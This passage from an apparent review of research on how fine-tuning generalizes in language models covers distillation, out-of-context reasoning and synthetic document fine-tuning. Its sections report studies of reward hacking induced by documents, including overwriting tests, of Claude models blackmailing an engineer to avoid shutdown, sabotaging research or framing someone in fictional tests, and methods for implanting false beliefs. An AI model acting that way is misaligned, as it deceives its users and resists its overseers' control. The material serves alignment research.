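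The experiment is good evidence that interference causes most of the loss of old facts. It does not rule out guessing on questions the model could never answer, because the researchers' definition of hallucination excludes those questions. Earlier work described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) provides some separate evidence of such guessing. In that work, fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses that their training data had paired with unfamiliar examples.

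### Learning the format without the facts

Since the model learns the format before the new facts, stopping training early would keep the format and leave out most of the facts. Kaplan and colleagues also found that training only the attention layers and freezing the rest can do this without depending on when training stops.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Known facts in the training set | Known facts held out for testing |
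|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |

Training only the attention layers taught the model to answer in the right format but taught it almost none of the new facts, and it kept nearly all the old ones.

For trainers who want the model to learn the new facts, the researchers used self-distillation. They trained the model for one pass on known facts, froze a copy, and then continued training the model on all the data with a penalty for departing from the copy's output probabilities. Accuracy on the held-out facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Both methods also reduced forgetting on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, though attention-only training improved the model's responses somewhat less than ordinary fine-tuning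 did.

A model can also learn a format from one set of facts and use it for another. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained two copies of a small model on invented capitals. One copy saw only statements such as "The capital of A is B", while the other saw the same facts in five forms, including "Capital of A: B". Both then saw the same statements about new countries. Afterwards, both could complete "The capital of X is" for nearly every new country. When given "- Capital of X:", a prompt neither had seen in that exact form, the first copy answered correctly 0.0% of the time and the second 97.7%.

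The preparation worked even when its facts were wrong, so training on false text can teach a useful format. After training on mismatched countries and capitals, a model averaged 68% on two unfamiliar forms of the question, compared with 1% after training on statements alone. But the effect depends on what the model already learned in pretraining. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model, answered the list form 60% of the time without this preparation.

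### Imitating a stronger model

In 2023, many developers hoped to copy ChatGPT's abilities by fine-tuning open models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, showed that much of the apparent success came from copying ChatGPT's style. They trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also gave a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitator 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

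However, the 13-billion-parameter imitator scored 15% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, while the original model scored 20% and ChatGPT 31%. Another copy of the original model, trained on about 6,000 ChatGPT-generated examples in the style of that test, reached 27%. Imitation could therefore improve a narrow ability when the data focused on it, but a broad mix of conversations transferred little except style. That style included some of ChatGPT's caution, and the imitators produced less toxic text.

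Training on a stronger model's output, usually called distillation, has since passed on much more ability. The Chinese company DeepSeek built R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company then fine-tuned six smaller models on 800,000 samples. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that these smaller models did better than the small models DeepSeek tried training directly with reinforcement learning.

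The amount of data mattered most on hard problems. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares DeepSeek's students with models trained on s1K, a small, carefully chosen set of reasoning examples. At 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek's student scored 83% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and the s1K model 37%. On MATH, an easier set of problems, the scores were 91% and 87%, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, both models scored 60%. The models started from slightly different versions of Qwen2.5 and AIME has few problems, so the exact gap is uncertain.

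These results are compatible with Gudibande and colleagues' earlier finding that targeted data and better base models helped. The newer students had both, and their training data also showed the steps that led to each answer. No single experiment here separates the effects of these three factors. Stronger teachers do not always produce better students. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 235 or 671 billion parameters often produced worse students than one with 32 billion.

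Style is still transferred along with the ability. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-8B originally backtracked 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens of reasoning. After training on another model's examples, which contained 0.23 backtracks per 1,000 tokens, its rate fell to 0.27. Students may also pick up more than wording. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that after distillation, a student's attention concentrated more on the same sentences of a reasoning text as its teacher's did. This suggests that the student processes the text more like its teacher, but it does not prove that they reason alike.

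### Political opinions and later behavior

Training a model on opinions about one subject can also change its opinions on others, in directions that are hard to predict. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer teams from the South. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both moved away from the original model's political beliefs, but their answers were usually similar to each other and had no clear political leaning.

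*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes models that were fine-tuned on openly liberal or conservative conversations and then asked about politics directly and about broader views of the world. Their answers shifted less as the questions moved further in meaning from the training data, but the fine-tuning still affected their behavior on a separate task that measured gender bias. A trainer who asked only these questions might have concluded that the effect was disappearing.

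The researchers also trained models on synthetic documents to implant claims about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This changed the models' sentiment on closely related questions, but not on loosely related ones, and did not change their behavior on other tasks. The researchers suggest that stated preferences carry over into actions more readily than beliefs implanted as facts. The two kinds of training data also covered different subjects, which may explain part of the difference.

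## How models learn what a text implies but does not say

Unlike the documents about factory farming, some documents change a model's behavior on other tasks even though they describe the behavior without giving examples of it. This is a case of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses or combines information from its training that is not in the prompt.

Out-of-context reasoning is an obstacle to two simple plans that assume a model learns only what its training text states. One is to teach a model about a behavior, without teaching it to behave that way, by training it only on descriptions of the behavior. The other is to keep a fact from a model by deleting every sentence that states it.

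### From a description to a behavior

The first detailed experiments used models that are now very old. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots and gave each a task. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Albatross answers incorrectly. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of these tasks. They gave it a chatbot's name and a question, and checked whether it did that chatbot's task. For Pangolin, it had to reply in German to an English prompt that didn't mention German.

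When the training set had 300 identical copies of each description, the model scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the score rose to 17%. Without paraphrases, adding examples of other chatbots' tasks did not help. Similarly, models could apply invented facts much better after training on varied examples. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions, but larger ones were better at acting on them.

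In a harder version, some documents said that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, and others said that Pangolin answers in German. The prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant. The best model scored 9% across all the tasks, but with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 answered in German most of the time, which required combining the two facts.

These scores are low, but a description can also affect what a model learns later. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of LLaMA-7B on nearly the same documents, leaving the descriptions of Pangolin out of one set. They then trained both copies with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The prompt asked, in English, for a movie review, and the reward was

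R = sentiment + 10 · German

where sentiment is between 0 and 1, and German is 1 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. The copy that had not read about Pangolin never discovered the bonus for German, and its reward leveled off at about 0.95. The other copy was writing 88% of its reviews in German after 500 steps and earned an average reward of 9.16. By then it also tended to answer in German when the prompt named a different chatbot. The documents had described German as a habit of Pangolin alone, but reinforcement learning turned it into a general habit of the model.

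### Facts that no sentence states

A model can also learn a fact that appears in none of its training documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and places with code names like "City 50337". One of these places was Paris. Each document gave one piece of evidence, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. A single distance only narrows the location to a circle, so several are needed to identify the place. The researchers added noise to the distances and left out known cities within 2,000 km of each coded place, so that the model could not infer its location from a nearby city.

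When asked directly which city the name stood for, the fine-tuned models were right 56% of the time, averaged over five hidden cities. They also used the answer in further inferences. When they had to pick out a food eaten in the hidden city from among foods from neighboring countries, they gave the correct one an average probability of 57%. No training example included a question about the city's identity or its food.

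The model had already learned roughly where Paris is, so treating "City 50337" as another name for Paris would account for all the distances at once. This probably requires a smaller change to the weights than memorizing thousands of separate distances, and gradient descent often favors small changes, as in the two-feature example. This explanation is only a guess, and Treutlein and colleagues left the mechanism for future work.

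There is evidence that the inference takes place during training. An ordinary GPT-3.5 that was given up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt, and was not allowed to write out its reasoning, did worse than the fine-tuned models. A model that could not work out the answer from examples in its prompt was unlikely to do so by recalling memorized examples at test time.

The method also worked on other kinds of hidden information, with varying success:

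- **Coins.** The researchers trained models on single flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. A reliable distinction between the two takes at least 122 flips. From the probabilities that the models gave for each bias, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.
- **Functions.** After training on pairs of inputs and outputs, models could write Python definitions of most of the simple functions, such as x + 14, but had trouble with more complicated ones.
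- **Unnamed functions.** When each example came from one of two functions and neither had a name, models could identify the pair more often than chance, but still performed poorly.

Models fine-tuned on examples of a behavior can also describe that behavior without having seen a description of it, according to earlier work cited in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025). Training answers can also imply something about the character of whoever would write them. Dubiński and colleagues recount that models trained to write insecure code without warning the user misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. Mukherjee and colleagues call this kind of spread persona generalization. They found a linear relation between behavior inside and outside the training subject that was similar across Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, so the extent of the spread is somewhat predictable.

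Treutlein and colleagues asked whether a developer can keep dangerous knowledge from a model by removing it from the training data. Their results show that removing explicit statements may not be enough, although they thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge from what remained. That reassurance is out of date. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is a somewhat different ability, because the problem is in the prompt, but tests of out-of-context reasoning also require answers without written steps.

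### Documents about reward hacking

Speaking German, as Pangolin does, is harmless, and the models that learned to do it were weak. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested a more serious trait on the company's own models. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that violates the intent of the request, such as replacing the tests meant to check a program. The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning, training on many generated documents that all take a chosen claim as true. One set of documents described Claude as often reward hacking, and the other described it as never doing so. Both sets discussed reward hacking and used related words about equally often, but neither included a demonstration.

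The researchers then gave the models tasks that tempted them to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a mediocre phone. The largest model of one series reward hacked at a rate of 4.7% before this training, 9.1% after training on the documents in which Claude hacks, and 3.5% after training on the ones in which it doesn't. For a model from Anthropic's Haiku line, the rate went from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and to 2.9% after the second. The pattern was less regular in smaller models. One did not hack more after the first set, and another did not hack less after the second. Many of the tasks had no clear boundary between cheating and doing what the user asked.

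Some of the documents in which Claude never hacks explained that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward. After training on the whole set, the largest model hacked less but reasoned about reward more often, in 2.2% of its responses instead of 0.5%. So documents written to discourage hacking also taught a way of thinking that the researchers associated with it.

Later training removed much of the effect. After realistic further training, the Haiku model trained on documents about Claude hacking no longer overwrote tests more often than the original model. Smaller differences in reward hacking remained, as did some differences in sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In another experiment, ordinary fine-tuning first reduced reward-seeking to a very low level. When the researchers then rewarded hacking, the models trained on documents about Claude hacking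 became substantially more reward-seeking than the others. As with Pangolin, the documents had affected how the models responded to later training.

It is not clear why these documents changed behavior when those about factory farming did not. The difference may be that these described the model itself. A document about Claude's habits directly describes how Claude would answer, while a fact about factory farming has to be applied before it affects an answer. The amount of text may also have mattered, since the Anthropic researchers used 92 million tokens for one set and 150 million for the other. They acknowledged that this was a lot and suggested that future work use smaller or more realistic sets. None of these experiments varied only the subject of the documents.

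### What pretraining text about AI does

Ordinary web text also describes how AI systems behave, and much of that description is fiction or speculation about AIs that turn against people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects the models trained on it. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. One model trained on ordinary text. For another, they removed most documents that mentioned AI. Two more trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs facing high-stakes decisions. The AIs chose the harmful action in one model's synthetic documents and the good action in the other's.

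Each test question had the model act as an AI assistant and choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to itself. For each of 2,671 questions, thousands of the synthetic documents described similar situations. The researchers generated no documents for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
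|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AIs had a large effect that carried over to the held-out questions, while those about misaligned AIs had a small effect that did not. The held-out questions are fairly similar to the others, since Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all of them in the same two-choice format. The second row is also hard to interpret because the filter removed text about AI in general, including neutral text, so removing negative portrayals may not have caused the improvement.

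All four models then received the same further training in conversation and safety. When told in a system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on documents about misaligned AIs now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target. If so, a text that initially strengthens an undesired trait can leave the model with less of it after later training.

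Developers don't have to retrain a model from the beginning to use this method. When the researchers added the documents about aligned AIs only in the last 1% of training, before the conversation and safety training, the final misalignment rate was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they included them throughout. The average score on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. The documents did not protect the models against emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned them on narrow bad examples. The models were small, and they only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than acting well over a long task.

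O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model to use a particular writing style everywhere but keep risky behavior to a special context. They first trained it on documents in which unsafe behavior belongs only to that context, which they marked with an invented word. They then fine-tuned it on answers that were both risky and written in that style. This partly worked in a model with 120 billion parameters, but not reliably in models of the same family with 30 and 550 billion parameters, so larger models are not necessarily better at applying such a rule.

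### When a good trait stays narrow

Safety training often has the opposite problem, in which a trait the developer wants everywhere appears only in situations like those in the training data. Anthropic had this problem with Claude 4. In fictional tests, models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary conversations, while in these tests the model worked on its own with tools.

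To reduce misbehavior, the researchers generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI could act unethically to achieve its goal but doesn't. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on them lowered its average rate of misbehavior on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%, even though every transcript showed the right decision in a situation very similar to those in the tests.

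The researchers then generated new answers to the same kind of scenarios, using a system prompt that encouraged careful ethical thinking, and removed this prompt before training. The AI in these transcripts made the same decisions but was more likely to discuss its ethics and values. With the best version of the prompt, misbehavior fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. The pattern was similar when every version used the same number of transcripts.

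In a very different set of examples, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and Claude gives a thoughtful answer. Claude itself faces no temptation and uses no tools. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehavior on the three tests as much as 85 million tokens of the similar cases had. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader automated audit of its behavior, whereas training on the similar cases did not reduce misbehavior on held-out measures from such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on similar cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

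The quality of the answers mattered more than whether the examples were unfamiliar. As the last step in preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehavior rate after training was 19%, hardly better than with no such training. The rewriting may have changed the advice as well as the explanations, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. The comparison within the similar cases is better evidence of that effect, because the decisions were the same and mainly the reasoning differed. Even there, the special system prompt may have changed other features of the answers.

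Kutasov and colleagues think that when a situation is unlike the safety training, the model falls back on what pretraining taught it about AIs. One piece of evidence is that Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Another is that training a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not involve blackmail and many were about ordinary difficult conversations.

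Here, out-of-context reasoning helps the trainer, because a model trained on descriptions of good character learns to behave that way. The model also learned the contents of the constitution better from documents than from question-and-answer conversations with the same information. The researchers suggest that models are used to taking in new facts from documents, and that conversations may teach a model that the assistant makes up answers about itself. But the model did not fully identify with the character in the documents. It answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself, and this difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

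A trait can also spread more widely if the training data includes more varied contexts. In another experiment, the researchers kept the users' harmful requests the same but added more complex system prompts and descriptions of tools, which the model never needed. Behavior on the blackmail and sabotage tests improved faster during training. Those tests also include tools and long system prompts, so the model may have learned that its safe behavior applies in such settings.

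Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and reports large improvements, but the methods have not solved the general problem. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) offers one explanation of why some training spreads and some does not. It proposes that a model acts as a somewhat different character under different prompts, and that what it learns under one prompt spreads further if that character is close to its default one. To test this, the researchers first trained a model under a special prompt, such as one that made it a "Competitor", to write what it would have written under its default prompt. This step used 8,000 pieces of ordinary web text, so it taught none of the behaviors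 under study. The researchers then trained the behaviors under the special prompt. In all nine conditions, the behaviors spread more widely than without the first step. For reward hacking under the Competitor prompt, the first step lowered the score for staying confined to the training context from 34.6 points to 2.0, so a method that helps good traits spread can also help bad ones spread.

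## Learning a claim without its label: text marked false, fictional or unreliable

A trainer may want a model to know about a false claim without believing it, for example so that it can recognize a common myth. The obvious precaution is to label the text containing the claim as false. The label indicates an epistemic frame, which is the stance a reader takes towards a text's claims, such as true, false, fictional or quoted. The desired trait is knowledge of the claim together with its frame, and the undesired trait is belief in the claim. Models handle such labels well when the document is in the prompt, but when they train on the same document, they tend to learn the claim without the label.

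### Implanting a belief on purpose

Much of the evidence comes from researchers who want models to believe false things, for instance to see how a model behaves when it thinks that nobody is testing it. Their usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which also produced the documents about reward hacking. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted claims such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They did so in three steps:

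1. They described, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. A language model listed types of document that could exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, then thought of specific documents of each type and wrote them. It then revised each one so that it supported the claim more directly and consistently.
3. They mixed 40,000 of these documents, about 500 tokens long on average, with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned a model on the mixture with LoRA. In most experiments this was Llama 3.3 70B, with one claim per model.

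Belief typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Generating the same number of documents from more varied instructions hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it made the model much better at using the claim in other tasks.

Training on the synthetic documents alone also taught the model to bring up the claim where it didn't belong. A model trained on a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned Relyvrio when a user asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Adding the web pages made such mentions less common. Slocum and colleagues reduced them further by starting each synthetic document with a fixed tag and leaving the tag out of the loss, so that the model learned to produce the subject after the tag rather than everywhere. Belief remained about as strong, so the method separated believing a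 claim from bringing it up, though the model still mentioned the subject somewhat more than before training.

Fine-tuning a model on a false claim can also make it worse at telling real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, asked models whether various things were real or fictional. Models given ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning on a single false claim did worse than the original model, although their scores on general exams had not fallen.

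### Three tests of belief

A model that repeats a claim may only have memorized sentences that state it. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured how much an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining, which they call belief depth. They tested for three properties.

The first is generality, or whether the model uses the claim when nobody mentions it. They asked the cake model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

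The second is robustness. The researchers told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also had it look for errors in a text supporting the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

The third is internal representation. The researchers trained a linear classifier, or truth probe, to tell true statements from false ones by the model's activations, then applied it to the implanted claims. In a stricter version, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained the probe on these as well, testing it each time on a claim it had not seen. This probe could use any linear difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements that held across subjects.

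Results depended heavily on how plausible the claim was to begin with.

| Type of claim | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often fragile | Detected |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Mostly detected |
| False event before the model's training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | Held | 3 of 5 undetected |
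| False event after the data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held | All undetected |

The last row is the least impressive, because these events were often already plausible to the original model. Across the 24 claims, implanting tended to work better when the original model gave the false option in a multiple-choice question a higher probability, with an R² near 0.6 on most tests.

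A well-written system prompt that asserted the claim also did well on generality, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Editing the weights directly, with a method that replaces single associations, did poorly on nearly every measure. Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it answers, kept the beliefs the documents had implanted through up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning, and changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

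These tests can give conflicting results. The gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but marked it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. The stricter probe is also hard to interpret, since a difference in representation need not mean disbelief. The probe may have detected that the synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than web text does. "Belief" is best read here as shorthand for behaviors that usually occur together.

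### Adding a warning to every document

Slocum and colleagues then put a warning at the top of every document. One version said the document was synthetic and that its purpose was to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarized the false story and pointed out which parts were wrong.

Both warnings weakened the model's belief in the egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on the more plausible claims. A more eye-catching warning, which called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better. Training on the labeled text did not make use of the model's ability to understand the label, since the model easily recognized the warning and called the documents false when the researchers showed them to it and asked whether they were trustworthy.

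Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found the same effect with Qwen3-8B and text marked as fictional. In one case, about 10,000 documents supported the claim that the pop star Ed Sheeran won the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics. Each document had strongly worded notices before and after it that none of it had happened. Across four sets of invented claims, models trained on labeled documents treated the claims as fictional in only about 9% of their answers, compared with about 15% for models trained on the same documents without labels, so the labels did not help.

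Labeling behavior as forbidden also seems to do little to keep models from learning it. Penman cites work by Mayne and colleagues, who found that models trained on examples of misbehavior marked as forbidden adopted it nearly as often as models trained on the same examples without the marking. They call the effect negation neglect.

One kind of label did work when Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations instead of documents. The system prompt set out the false story, called it false, and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed this prompt, the model did not believe the claim. They suggest that the instruction activated a role-playing character, so training changed that character and not the model's normal one. A simpler explanation is that the prompt already made the false answers likely, so the errors were small and there was little to learn. These experiments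 can't fully distinguish the two, because the warning that lacked the instruction to pretend, which did not prevent belief in the plausible claims, also did not give the model the whole false story in advance. The instruction to pretend was less effective at the top of documents, where it prevented belief in the egregious claims but only weakened belief in the others.

### Why the label has so little effect

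Penman suggests that models may learn the claim without the label because the label is such a small part of the text. Slocum and colleagues' shorter warning is 16 words long and precedes a document of about 500 tokens, so it makes up about 4% of the total. The rest is written as if the claim were true. A warning that is worded the same way every time also soon becomes predictable, and a model learns very little from tokens it already predicts well.

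The number of tokens is probably not the whole explanation, because the longer warning, with its list of errors, worked no better than the short one. Another reason may be that labeled documents don't determine what the model should do without the label. Suppose a document continues "Sheeran won the" with "gold". Training makes "gold" more likely in this context, whether or not a notice at the top calls the story fictional. The model could learn to predict "gold" only after such a notice, or it could learn that Sheeran won. Both fit the data equally well, just as capitalized Spanish and capitalized English both fit the arithmetic problems. No document in the set shows how someone who knows the story is false would answer a question about the race.

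Penman reports that Mayne and colleagues found that training favors the second solution, which ignores the label. A set of weights that respects the label exists, but it is unstable, and continued fine-tuning eventually moves the model away from it. Similarly, models trained on direct statements about the capital of Andoria, an invented country, gave "Copperton" a high probability even after the words "is not".

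### When models learn which source to trust

Slocum and colleagues also tested a subtler label, the credibility of the source. They had a model rewrite the documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known, fictional but believable, or absent. These changes made no difference to belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

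An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that a model can learn to believe one source more than another. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned Pythia, a small open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages.

In the first stage, the training set contained definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and separate questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did (queen). Each definition began with one of two tags, random six-character strings that replaced the word "is". Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if an unreliable definition identified abc as Socrates, the answers about abc would be false of Socrates. Because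 the tags were meaningless, the model could learn which to rely on only from whether the definitions agreed with the answers.

In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases and no questions. A third of the definitions had the reliable tag, a third had the unreliable one, and a third had a tag that the model had not seen in the first stage. Nothing in this data rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, and its loss was nearly the same for all three groups. Yet it later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag than when they had the unreliable one. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it was larger when the question asked directly for the name behind an alias.

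On that direct question, however, the model did even better with definitions that had the new tag than with those that had the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. It suggests that training had reduced the model's reliance on definitions with the unreliable tag more than it had increased its reliance on those with the reliable tag. When they trained the model on the data from both stages at once, it did best with the reliable tag.

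A possible mechanism follows from the formula for how a step on one token changes another, since the effect depends on how well the two gradients line up. After the first stage, the gradient of a new definition was more similar to the gradients of the matching questions and answers when the definition had the reliable tag than when it had the unreliable tag. A step on a definition with the reliable tag would then also improve the answers. The researchers measured this before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, so the difference came from the first stage. They do not know why the gradients line up this way.

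The two findings are compatible because the training data differed. In the first stage of the alias experiment, the tag predicted which statements would help with other training examples, so using it lowered the loss. In the experiments with warnings and credible sources, nothing else in the training data depended on whether the claim was true, so a model could learn the documents just as well while ignoring the label.

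The alias experiment also measured a difference between two sources, which doesn't show that the model rejected the worse one. In the first stage, false definitions made answers slightly worse than no definitions, so the model absorbed some of their content even while the data contradicted it. In another test, without the first stage, the researchers used "is" and "is not" as the tags. Direct questions about identity showed that the model had learned the "is" statements better, but questions about attributes, such as the country where the person lived, did not. So even an ordinary negation had only a partial effect, although it was right next to the claim and made up much of the text. The alias data was also artificial, with short definitions rather than tens of thousands of realistic documents repeating one claim.

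If this explanation is right, a trainer could make warnings work by first training the model on many labeled documents, together with questions and answers that treat the documents' claims as false. Neither group tested this on realistic text. Sutradhar and Roger did the opposite, teaching a model to believe whatever appears in a certain tag. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, each document preceded by its claim in the tag. They then put new claims in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning the prompt as their source. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. Under repeated objections, the model gave up these beliefs more easily than beliefs from ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning.

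At the lowest of three learning rates, training raised the model's belief in a claim only when the tag contained the claim. At the two higher rates, the model also came to believe the claims when the tag was absent. This may partly explain why warnings fail, since strong training on a claim could lead the model to believe it outside the context in which it appeared.

### Changing the gradient instead of the text

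Penman's remedy leaves the label out of the text altogether. Penman trained a set of small networks, called Goggles, that change the weight updates so that a model learns a document's claims as fictional. One such network sits at each LoRA addition. For every token, it reads the addition's input, the error signal that arrives at its output, and what the addition already contributes. From these it computes a correction r, and the update uses

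g + r

in place of the ordinary gradient g. The networks work only during training. The result is an ordinary LoRA addition, which a developer can merge into the model as usual.

The Goggles themselves have to learn which corrections to make, and this takes two loops. The inner loop fine-tunes a LoRA addition on documents about an invented subject, with no label in the text, while the Goggles correct each update. The outer loop then checks the result against a teacher. The teacher is the original model with the document in its prompt and an instruction to treat it as fictional, so it can use the label in the way that models do well. Its answers name the planted details and call them fictional. The outer loop adjusts the Goggles to reduce

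KL(claims) + KL(unrelated questions)

where each KL measures how far the fine-tuned model's token probabilities are from the teacher's. The first term rewards answers that treat the claims as fictional, and the second keeps the model's other answers close to the original.

Tracing the effect of every correction through a long inner run would take too much memory, so Penman ran the inner loop in groups of 20 steps and traced the effects through only two stretches of three steps in each group. The runs had to start short and lengthen gradually, because training the Goggles diverged when the runs were long from the start. The training material covered about 4,000 invented subjects, with 40,000 documents and around ten questions per subject. It also included four of the larger sets from Mayne and colleagues.

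Penman tested the finished Goggles on subjects that were not in their training. Two of these, Sheeran and an invented dentist in Portland, each had a large set of documents. The others were 24 invented novelists and 50 invented things from different fields, each with its own short training run. A second version of the Goggles framed the document more specifically, as a test planted by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The table gives the share of answers that treated the planted content as false.

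| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled documents | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents labeled as fictional | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Goggles, fictional frame | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Goggles, Redwood frame | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |

Penman's overall figure of about 91% matches the average over both frames. The plain fictional frame alone averages 88%. Scores on two general tests, TruthfulQA and GPQA, stayed within the margin of error of the original model's.

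The share of answers that treat the content as false doesn't fully measure success. A model that had learned nothing about Sheeran's supposed victory would also deny it, so the first column doesn't show that the model learned the story as fiction. The Redwood version provides better evidence. On the questions about the dentist, 79% of the answers that rejected the claim also named Redwood's test as its origin, while answers to neutral questions never did. The model must have learned to connect the dentist with Redwood's test, since neither the documents nor the questions mentioned it.

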